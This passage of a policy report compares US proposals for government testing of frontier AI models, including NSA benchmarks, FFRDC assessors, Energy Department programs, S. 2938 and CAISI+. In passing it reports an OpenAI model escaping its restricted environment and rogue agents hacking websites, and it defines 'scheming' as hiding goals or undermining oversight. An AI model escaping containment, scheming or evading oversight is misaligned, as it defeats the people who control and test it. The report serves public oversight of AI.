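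Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps to write the classified benchmarks for hacking ability, and its director decides which models count as "covered". Liu worries that the director could designate a model that doesn't need it, which would waste the developer's time and the government's effort, or clear a dangerous model, which would then go out without safeguards. Companies may also stop volunteering, since they can't see the benchmarks or check that the NSA applies them equally to their competitors.

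Liu therefore wants the Defense Department to designate FFRDCs as third-party assessors. The memo names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure facilities and contracts with the Department of Defense. The department could give them the work through task orders under their existing sponsoring agreements, without the procedure for setting up a new center.

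The agencies named in the order would still write the benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, Defense would assign it to one of the centers, and the developer would give that center access directly. Staff would test the model in an isolated environment and keep full logs. They might check, for example, whether it could find and exploit software weaknesses and whether its safeguards survived repeated attempts to break them. Their classified report would state, for each benchmark, whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it, or had inconclusive results, and would explain the limits of the tests. The director of the NSA would then make the final decision, as now.

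Liu borrows this division of labor from FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. Independent assessors examine a service and write a report, and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. Liu's plan avoids a weakness of FedRAMP, where the cloud company normally hires and pays its own assessor. Under the plan, the Defense Department would pay, and the limits on FFRDCs' outside work would prevent them from taking developers' money, so the centers would have nothing to gain financially from either result.

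However, their sponsor has an interest in the outcome. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on Liu's list. That center would be an odd choice for checking the NSA's judgment, and the proposal would lose little without it.

Liu concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. That seems right, because a director who wanted to clear a model that an outside center had found to exceed the threshold would have to overrule a written report with the evidence attached. Now, the director may never receive such a report from anyone outside the government.

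Liu's assessors would check the NSA's technical work, but the public would learn very little from this because the reports would be classified. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about the testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

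Using existing centers would mostly save time rather than money. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for facilities, hiring and computing, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. This is roughly what FAS expected TACK, the small version of the new Commerce laboratory, to cost. If Defense could not find the full amount, Liu suggests starting with a smaller one-year pilot.

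The centers would need an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years (one person's work for a year) annually, though Liu calls this estimate very general and hypothetical. Evaluations would take 20 to 30 of those staff-years, and secure infrastructure and reports would take the rest. Congress caps the department's FFRDC work at 6,053 staff-years, so even the higher estimate is less than 1% of the cap.

Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which works out at around one staff-year each. Finishing one within the order's 30-day window would take about a dozen people working full time. That sounds reasonable for running existing tests, but it would leave little staff capacity for other models when several companies finish theirs in the same month, as they tend to do.

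Liu considered giving the job to CAISI but rejected the idea. CAISI's budget is so limited that it might not be able to complete the required number of evaluations in 30 days. The order also keeps authority with national security agencies, and CAISI is not one. The budget problem is also an argument for giving CAISI more money, but the lack of authority is harder to overcome while the order stands.

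Liu's plan would give NIST the smaller role of publishing criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive covered models early. The order sets no such criteria, and early access is commercially valuable, so Liu fears that well-connected companies could get it while smaller operators of critical infrastructure miss out.

### The TEST AI Act

The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act, or TEST AI Act, would have NIST use the Energy Department's staff and facilities to build testbeds. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, first introduced it in October 2023 with support from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the text and reported the bill to the full Senate on 17 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

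The 2024 version of the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) would have had NIST and the Energy Department jointly lead a pilot program lasting up to seven years. They would have tested AI systems by attacking them, then helped the systems' owners fix the weaknesses. An agreement between the two agencies would have given NIST the access it needed to Energy's resources, personnel and facilities, including a classified testbed if necessary. That testbed could have examined vulnerabilities with consequences as serious as the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

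Luján tried again in May 2025 with a milder bill. Under the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), NIST would lead a program, in coordination with Energy, to assess whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards, which could cover reliability, security, privacy and bias, among other things. The bill no longer explicitly provides for a classified testbed. NIST would still have access to Energy's facilities, but only as determined by the energy secretary, who could give other work priority. The 2024 version did not contain that condition.

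The timetable could also leave NIST little time to build the testbeds on which the program depends. The departments would have 180 days to sign their agreement and another 90 to set up a working group of up to ten officials and outside experts. The group would then have a year to write a strategy. If each step took as long as the bill allows, almost 21 months would pass, leaving NIST only three months to build the testbeds.

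Both versions focus on AI that federal agencies use, and the 2024 version adds systems that agencies are considering. That scope would include some frontier models, since agencies buy commercial AI products. It would probably exclude unreleased models, unless an agency was already considering them. The bill would therefore do more to connect NIST with the national laboratories than to establish a system of pre-deployment testing.

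Neither version authorizes any money, even though the laboratories' supercomputers and scientists are already committed to other work.

Luján said the TEST AI Act would draw on the talent of the national laboratories (MeriTalk, 2025). Four of the bill's five Senate sponsors in 2025 came from New Mexico, Tennessee, Illinois and Idaho, which all have Energy Department laboratories, so local interest may also have contributed to their support. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act* (2025), lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

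Proposals for joint testbeds have continued since this bill. The Future of AI Innovation Act includes testbeds with the national laboratories, and its sponsors based parts of the act on NAIAC reports, according to the Office of Senator Young (2026). A draft bill from June 2026 also includes such testbeds and would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation testbed without waiting for Congress. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

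### National laboratories and frontier models

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants the laboratories to do more than test the government's own software. At a hearing on 30 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, she rejected the idea of letting AI companies certify their own models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argues that federal agencies must lead testing, including the national laboratories and government experts on cyber, biological and nuclear threats.

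Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a witness, made the most specific argument for the laboratories. He pointed out that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts, many of them at the laboratories, and said it should use all of them to understand what new models can do. Cantwell agreed that the work would need some of the smartest people in government, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Intelligent Networks* (2026).

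This argument is very strong for nuclear weapons, where the tests depend on classified designs. It is weaker for hacking, where AI companies and private security firms also employ excellent people. Still, OpenAI's model had escaped from the restricted environment the company was running it in, so hacking tests might be safer at a laboratory that keeps some of its networks physically separate from the internet.

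Ramzanali also warned against relying on model tests alone. Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs biological materials and perhaps a commercial laboratory that takes orders online. The government could also set controls on those materials and laboratories.

The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee already does research on AI security. In 2023 it opened the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER), with partners including the Air Force's research laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. According to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*, the center studies how attackers can fool or corrupt AI systems, and develops ways to test AI products. It began with cybersecurity, biometrics, the analysis of satellite and map data, and nuclear nonproliferation.

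CAISER has access to computing power that CAISI would struggle to match. Its researchers use Frontier, a supercomputer that can perform more than a billion billion calculations a second. With a tool called Photon, they can run a very large number of test inputs through a model at once to look for vulnerabilities. They can also test AI on a mock network with simulated malware, which is close to what a test of a hacking agent requires. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* calls CAISER the nation's premier center of its kind, but this is the laboratory's assessment of its own center.

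The laboratory's description does not mention tests of unreleased commercial models. In May 2024 Oak Ridge announced a partnership with Vanderbilt on testing AI for national security. The announcement, published by a group of the laboratory's supporters (FORNL, 2024), described CAISER as able to train and test the largest AI models. The partnership's first task, however, was to help the Air Force trust autonomous vehicles such as the X-62A, an experimental jet that AI can fly.

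### The objection that these centers have other missions

In its memo on NAIL, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ruled out the existing centers, saying that none of them focused on the problems most important to the Commerce Department, including measurement for international standards and the security questions behind export controls.

This is unconvincing as a claim about what the centers can do. CAISER studies the weaknesses of AI itself at a Department of Energy laboratory, for the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security. The Software Engineering Institute began handling computer emergencies within weeks of the Morris worm. FFRDCs accept new kinds of work when an agency wants it and can pay for it.

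The objection is much stronger as a claim about priorities. CAISER, at Oak Ridge, had one of the world's fastest supercomputers and a general interest in AI security. Its partnership with Vanderbilt began with the Air Force's jets because the Air Force was the customer. Oak Ridge had no duty to test chatbots for the Commerce Department, which will have to pay if it wants part of a center's time.

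CERT shows that such an arrangement can last. The Defense Department still sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, but Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now supports CERT. NAIAC had this example in mind when it proposed shared sponsorship for ALRT. However, every extra customer makes a center's purpose a little vaguer, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has already raised concerns about FFRDCs drifting from their missions. Liu replies that mission drift is a management problem and does not make the centers' technical work worse. That is fair, but bad management could still delay an urgent evaluation while a center finishes another customer's project.

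The objection mostly doesn't apply to Liu's own plan, which assigns defense work to defense centers and sets aside staff-years for it. It applies more to the TEST AI Act, under which NIST, a Commerce Department agency, would borrow scientists and supercomputer time from the Energy Department. The 2025 version doesn't guarantee NIST a specific amount of either.

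## AI evaluation in the Department of Energy

If the Department of Energy ran AI evaluations itself, NIST would not have to borrow the department's scientists and supercomputers. The department's 17 laboratories had a scientific workforce of about 40,000 in September 2024 and operated the world's two fastest supercomputers, according to *The Department of Energy’s Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), a hearing record from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Some of the laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they already have classified networks, staff with security clearances, and people who know which information about nuclear weapons is dangerous. The department also traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, which is still the usual comparison for proposals that the government do something very large and urgent.

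### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

In May 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed an AI safety effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, first in Politico and a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). At the time, forecasters expected AI to match a typical college-educated person on most tasks by 2026. Hammond thought normal government channels were too slow to prepare for that.

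Under Hammond's proposal, the government would compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate in a public-private venture. Officials embedded in the Energy Department, or in another civilian agency such as NIST, would oversee it. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and work together on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Hammond hoped this would stop them from racing each other.

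The venture's first job would be to sort AI research into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories:

- **Green:** Low-risk work that uses or extends existing models. Companies would carry on as before, and nearly all commercial products would fall here.
- **Orange:** Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Developers would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private.
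- **Red:** The riskiest research, including training runs so large that the government would allow them only in its own secure data centers.

Training compute could serve as a rough boundary between the tiers. Officials might have to lower that threshold if someone found a more efficient way to train models. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture.

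Hammond suggested that the Energy Department's AI office oversee the secure data centers, which would have no connection to outside networks. Researchers there would test the limits of models and look for signs of deception or power-seeking. They might also deliberately train models to misbehave, which Hammond considered too risky for a private company. Academics could study the internal workings of large models at other government data centers, which would also be used to train models for agencies with sensitive data.

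The government would also build models far more powerful than companies could justify commercially, to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at about $24 billion in today's money, so getting well ahead for several billion dollars seemed affordable in 2023. The plan depends on outspending the companies, and it would cost far more now.

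The project could also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Hammond admits that it might jump straight to a superintelligence, but would rather find out under controlled conditions. That is reasonable if the controls work, but the project is partly meant to test whether they do.

Hammond presents his proposal as an alternative to regulation and dismisses broad licensing rules because they would not stop people from misusing open-source models. But the red tier would be stricter than most licenses, since a company could not train its largest models on its own computers. Members of Congress proposed the public funding and the mandatory requirements for companies in separate bills.

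### The Department of Energy AI Act and FASST

The department already had its own plan, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which was before the Senate energy committee by September 2023 as a program costing several billion dollars a year. In *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy’s Role*, Kaushik (2023) supported it on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, partly because the department could use its own AI tools to test tools built by others, including foreign models that US regulators cannot reach.

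Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then chairman of the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, tried to put FASST into law in July 2024. The department published a road map for the program the same month, promising to build the "world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", as Utility Dive reported.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), FASST would have prepared scientific data for training, built computers, developed models and adapted them to problems in science, energy and national security. The national laboratories would have competed to host at least eight research centers. Each center would have had a director employed by its laboratory, a research goal to reach within seven years, and at least $30 million a year for five to seven years.

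The bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* gives the total as $12 billion. Eight centers at the minimum funding level would have used $240 million, a tenth of each year's funding. At least another tenth would have gone to education and training. The department would also have had to hire and train at least 500 new researchers.

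The bill would also have created a program for the Department of Energy to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems, in consultation with the Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The program would have started from a list of seven dangerous abilities: generating classified information; helping to make nuclear weapons; helping with chemical, biological and similar threats; writing malware; undermining public trust; deceiving human operators; and acting autonomously against people's intentions.

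The bill includes deception and autonomy, which is surprising for a bill about energy research. FAS's later memo on a Commerce laboratory touched on loss of control only indirectly. But the bill's risk program had no budget of its own and covered only risks relevant to the Energy Department's missions. The department was supposed to seek partnerships with companies, but it could not have forced them to hand over a model.

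The energy committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the full Senate. The new text, which the U.S. Congress published on 21 November 2024, kept the eight centers, the 500 researchers and the risk program. It added two risks to the list: vulnerability to data theft by hackers, and any unforeseen risk the energy secretary might identify. It dropped the $2.4 billion a year and the $30 million minimum for each center. The only funding it still authorized was for vetting foreign visitors to the laboratories.

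Representatives Williams of New York and Bonamici introduced a related bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have provided $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the original Senate figure, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

### AI for science and the testing of AI

Manchin told the September 2024 hearing that the bill would both develop AI models for energy and national security and "verify the safety of new large language models". These are very different jobs, and the department's witness, Helena Fu, described FASST almost entirely as an effort to develop models.

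Fu explained how FASST's models would differ from commercial ones by referring to a ChatGPT poem about the committee that Senator Angus King of Maine had just read out. The poem mentioned a senator from Texas, a state with no seat on the committee. Fu said commercial models learn from text that people have put on the internet, whereas FASST's models would learn from scientific data of known origin and follow the laws of physics, because a mistake in running the electricity grid could cause a blackout.

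Most of the bill's $12 billion would have paid for AI for science, so describing it as a $12 billion safety program is misleading. Scientific AI and safety testing can share computers and some scientists, but success at one is weak evidence of ability at the other. A model that predicts how a new battery material will behave needs good measurements, and researchers can check its predictions by making the material. Testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist requires access to the company's model, people who are good at misusing it, and a secure place to keep the results.

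The department was already testing commercial models without FASST. Fu told the senators that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, had been evaluating open and proprietary models since before President Biden's order on AI in October 2023. Data scientists worked with nuclear and radiological experts to find out how capable the models were. The department was also negotiating an agreement to share this expertise with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

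The NNSA's testing of AI models is a stronger reason to give the Department of Energy a role than the size of its supercomputers, since few other organizations could judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb was right. It also supports keeping that role fairly small, because the NNSA used existing staff and planned to help the Commerce Department's testers rather than replace them.

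Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told the same hearing that his lab, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore had all set up groups to defend AI systems against attack. One threat was data poisoning through public websites filled with false information. Oak Ridge had also worked with Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD on software for training a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on the lab's Frontier supercomputer.

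Manchin's main argument was that the government had already paid for the laboratories, so there was no point in building the same thing elsewhere. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron sent a joint letter of support. All five are chip or computer companies and stood to gain if the laboratories bought more hardware.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit their largest models for testing. It would not create research centers or fund science.

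Under Section 2 of the bill, the program's purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for deciding how to oversee AI.

Section 3 of the bill makes the program mandatory for any AI system whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Biden's order used the same number, and at the 2024 hearing Fu had called it an imperfect measure of a model's abilities. Frontier would need roughly three years to do that many calculations at its speed on conventional scientific work, although supercomputers handle the less precise arithmetic used in AI much faster. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. A smaller model with dangerous skills could therefore remain outside the program for a long time.

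A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a model for commercial use, or who takes steps to start training one. This would include the big AI companies and perhaps a startup that makes major changes to someone else's very large open model.

The same section lists the "adverse AI incidents" that the tests should help predict. They include loss of human control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives people by hiding its abilities or goals or by undermining oversight. The list also covers serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market. Testers can look for scheming in a laboratory, but it is hard to see what experiment could predict whether a model is about to cause large job losses.

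Section 4 contains the duties. Every covered developer must participate and must give the energy secretary whatever the program needs on request. That can include:

- the model's code
- its training data
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- details of its design and training

No one may release a covered model for commercial use or as open source without meeting these duties. The fine is at least $1 million per day of violation, with no maximum.

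The bill's only condition for release is that the developer cooperate with testing, so it could still launch a model that did badly in every test. The bill leaves unclear how much cooperation is enough. It sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests, so an official might be able to delay a launch by asking for more documents.

Section 5 gives the department 90 days after enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would run standardized, classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, it would arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. It would give each developer a formal report on the risks found. It would also recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and help Congress judge whether AI might exceed human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would draw up options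 for preventing or managing it, including nationalization.

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it at least once a year. The plan would have to analyze the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need. If the department took its full 90 days to open the program, it would have only nine months to run tests and write the plan. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

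The bill places the program "within the Department of Energy" but doesn't mention the national laboratories, and it lets the secretary decide who does the testing. The secretary would almost certainly turn to the laboratories, but the bill reserves no staff or computer time for the testing. It also doesn't authorize any money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out.

FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Blumenthal as saying that the program would provide the public with information about AI's benefits and pitfalls. But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Test reports go to the developers, and the oversight plan goes to Congress, which might not release it.

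In September 2026, after rogue AI agents had hacked public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, which had been introduced a year earlier. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to the text of the bill as introduced. In their letter, the senators argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley was also planning a separate bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

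### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on 24 November 2025, eight weeks after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. The order gave the Energy Department a large AI program, different from the one in the bill, to build an AI platform from the government's scientific data. According to COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’*, the order's stated aims include training scientific models and creating AI agents to "test new hypotheses" and automate research. These aims do not include testing the AI itself for danger.

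Genesis resembles FASST, though it came from a president of the other party. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as building "the world's most powerful scientific platform", which is very close to the promise in the FASST road map. The administration thus started much of Manchin and Murkowski's science program without waiting for Congress to pass a bill like theirs. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to its *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

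In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced the first large group of Genesis Mission projects, nearly 300, after receiving applications from all 50 states. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists their fields as energy, discovery science and national security. Two of the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, would lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the whole mission at $5 billion. After a further round in October, the first-year total was 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

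The Genesis Mission's announced purposes do not include testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls Genesis the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, bringing 15 agencies together with industry and universities, and does not mention such testing. Genesis scientists will have to check whether their models give correct answers, and some of the national security projects may look for weaknesses in AI systems. But checking a model's predictions against a materials experiment is quality control on a research tool, and would not show whether a commercial model could help someone attack a power station.

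Genesis could make it harder to add a testing program. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to answer reports that the office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If existing research programs have to compete for money with a project the president favors, a new testing program without its own funding would probably do worse than they do.

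### Objections to the Energy Department

The most practical objection is that the laboratories are too removed from commercial AI. Fu emphasized that most of their AI work serves science, and their staff may know little about how people get around a chatbot's safeguards. Supporters can point to the NNSA's tests of proprietary models and, since October 2026, to industry's part in Genesis. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

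That should make frontier models familiar tools at the laboratories, but a physicist who uses one to write simulation code learns very little about whether it would help a terrorist. The department would also have to judge models made by companies that have given it gifts. The objection matters much less for nuclear risks than for general testing of AI agents, where the department would have to hire or train many of its experts.

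Another worry is the weapons laboratories' culture of secrecy. S. 2938 calls for classified testing of every covered model, even for harms to the labor market, which don't involve state secrets. At the 2024 hearing, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming cited an unclassified MITRE report on counterintelligence at the laboratories, which the energy secretary had later classified. Barrasso suspected the department of hiding its failures. The department may have had a better reason, but outsiders could not tell, and they would have the same problem with a classified report on an AI model.

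The department's history with dangerous materials is also mixed. Hawley spent much of the question time at that hearing on the radioactive waste left by wartime work at Oak Ridge and in St. Louis, and on compensation for the people exposed to it. He chose the same department to test AI a year later, so he presumably does not think this history disqualifies it.

Weapons are only part of the Department of Energy's work. Outside scientists use its 34 research facilities, and Oak Ridge extended the life of an older supercomputer, Summit, partly so that university researchers could use it for AI. The department could keep its tests of AI for nuclear risks classified and do much of the other testing at its open laboratories. This seems sensible, though S. 2938 would need to be amended to encourage it.

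The laboratories' openness is a security problem, because a laboratory that held the weights of every leading American model would be an attractive target for spies. According to the findings in the rewritten Department of Energy AI Act, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Many were presumably doing harmless research. Kaushik warned in 2023 that a model trained on classified data would give adversaries a single point of attack, and a collection of companies' weights would have the same weakness.

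Fu said the department screens foreign visitors and restricts what they can work on. Hammond's data centers, cut off from outside networks, would offer stronger protection. The department could also leave the weights with the companies and test the models on the companies' computers. S. 2938 allows this, since developers hand over weights only on request. The testers might then have to take classified questions about bombs into a private company's building.

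Finally, some critics fear that testing would lead to regulation. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security rules for industry, called S. 2938 a "de facto regulatory scheme" and said it was certain to grow into an active one. The "de facto" label is fair, because a company that must hand over its weights or pay $1 million a day is regulated in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the department cannot forbid a launch because of a bad result.

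The second part of the objection is overstated. The program would expire after seven years, the secretary could not widen the definition of a covered model without Congress, and licensing would need a new law. But the bill orders the secretary to recommend licensing requirements within a year, whatever the tests show. Hawley and Blumenthal present the program as a way to gather evidence before Congress decides how to regulate, yet that order assumes licensing is necessary. They could weaken the objection considerably by letting the secretary conclude that no license is needed.

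## A larger testing office inside the Commerce Department

The Energy Department would have to build most of a general testing program for frontier models. The Commerce Department already has one in CAISI, which by May 2026 had agreements with five leading American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. But CAISI is short of money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A software trade group complained, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Todd Young, that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times CAISI's staff and funding.

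### The case for building on CAISI

Enlarging an office takes fewer steps than founding a laboratory. Commerce would not have to publish a notice of intent, find an operator or show that no existing center could do the work. The developers have also already negotiated how CAISI gets access to unreleased models. A new tester would need its own agreements, and companies that have just settled one set of terms have little reason to negotiate another quickly.

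CAISI's staff are government officials, which matters for decisions that contractors may not make, known in federal law as "inherently governmental functions". The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to put CAISI into law, would require outside fellows and contractors to certify that they will not perform these functions. An outside laboratory could report that a model gives good advice on making nerve gas, but it could not restrict the model's export, license the firms that audit its developer, or speak for the United States in talks with another government. Officials can do those things if Congress gives them the power. CAISI has almost no such power today, so this argument is mostly about powers it could gain later.

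### CAISI+

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo from around mid-2025, is the most ambitious plan for the office. It proposes an enlarged version called CAISI+, which would do the research itself. Under the NAIL plan, which FAS also published, CAISI would supervise an outside laboratory.

The CAISI+ memo also focuses less on trade and more on catastrophes, such as biological attacks and loss of human control over AI. One of its examples is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Tests could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so Anthropic added safeguards.

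CAISI+ would have separate directorates for evaluations, research and emergencies. The evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous skills and for behavior such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers would work on alignment, control and security, and the office would also fund research elsewhere. FAS argues that the office would benefit companies as well as the public, because one disaster could set back AI as the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power.

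The emergency directorate is the most unusual part of the proposal. The director of CAISI+ would by law be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. The director could put urgent threats into the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence, and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" similar to the government's terrorism warnings. The director could also call emergency meetings of the NSC's Principals Committee, whose members include cabinet secretaries.

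It is hard to imagine a president agreeing to that last power, which would let the head of an office inside NIST summon the commerce secretary, who is several levels above them, and the secretaries of state and defense. A right to send warnings straight to the White House is more realistic, and two of the House texts from June 2026 include a modest form of it. Executive Order 14409 has since made a chief AI adviser at Commerce less likely, because it gives the NSA's director the final say on models' cyber capabilities.

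FAS is most specific about computing. Some tests need a model's weights, so CAISI+ would have to host the model on its own machines, where a foreign intelligence service might try to steal it. This cluster could be fairly small. FAS cites an estimate of 128 to 512 top-end AI chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The difficult part would be securing the cluster, which would have to meet Security Level 5, the highest in a scheme from the research organization RAND, by withstanding attacks from the most capable states. FAS relies on a consulting firm, Gladstone AI, for the view that no existing data center or AI company is secure enough. The core facility would therefore have no connection to outside networks, and CAISI+ would run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers. FAS concludes that if the government could not build such a facility in time,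 CAISI+ could not hold models' weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, and its tests would suffer badly.

FAS estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lowest running cost is nearly seven times CAISI's annual funding. Between 40% and 60% of the staff would do technical research, and another 25% to 35% would attack models, assess misuse and manage security. FAS expects the office to recruit 80 to 150 technical staff.

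Most of the money would come from new appropriations. FAS also mentions partnerships with technology companies and donations through a NIST Foundation. Either could result in the office taking money from the companies whose models it tests.

The schedule was optimistic even in 2025. FAS wanted CAISI+ to reach full capacity by early 2027, with construction of the secure facility starting 12 to 18 months into the project and full operation from month 18. A facility that had to be more secure than any existing data center could easily take longer. The first steps were more practical. They were to borrow classified computers from the Energy Department and agree with developers on access to models in an emergency. CAISI achieved something close to the first step in May 2026, when its new agreements allowed tests in classified environments.

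FAS was cautious about new legal powers and asked the White House to study whether existing laws would be enough, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The White House would then tell Congress about any gaps. Possible new powers included access to models for safety tests and oversight of large computing clusters. CAISI+ might also be able to subpoena evidence after an accident, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash.

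FAS and the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute want much the same special hiring powers. In Congress, Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored every bill to put CAISI into law. In exchange for this legal basis, the bills usually promise companies that CAISI will not regulate them.

### The bills

Congress considered a larger testing office in 2024, when the existing one was still called the AI Safety Institute. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act that year with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The House Science Committee approved its own bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. It would have created a center to keep the country ahead in evaluating the "robustness, resilience,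 and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Neither bill would have required companies to take part.

A third bill would have created a regulator. In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a retiring Utah Republican, proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier developers' safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. The later bills to put CAISI into law mostly avoid anything like this office.

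The four sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act reintroduced it on 26 February 2026 as S. 3952. According to the Office of Senator Young, the new version reflects the AI Action Plan and Commerce's "pro-innovation rebranding" of CAISI. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The bill also lists 17 functions. Some have little to do with frontier models, such as listing occupations that need training and looking for ways to use AI against fraud, and these could occupy a small office for a year without any testing for dangerous capabilities.

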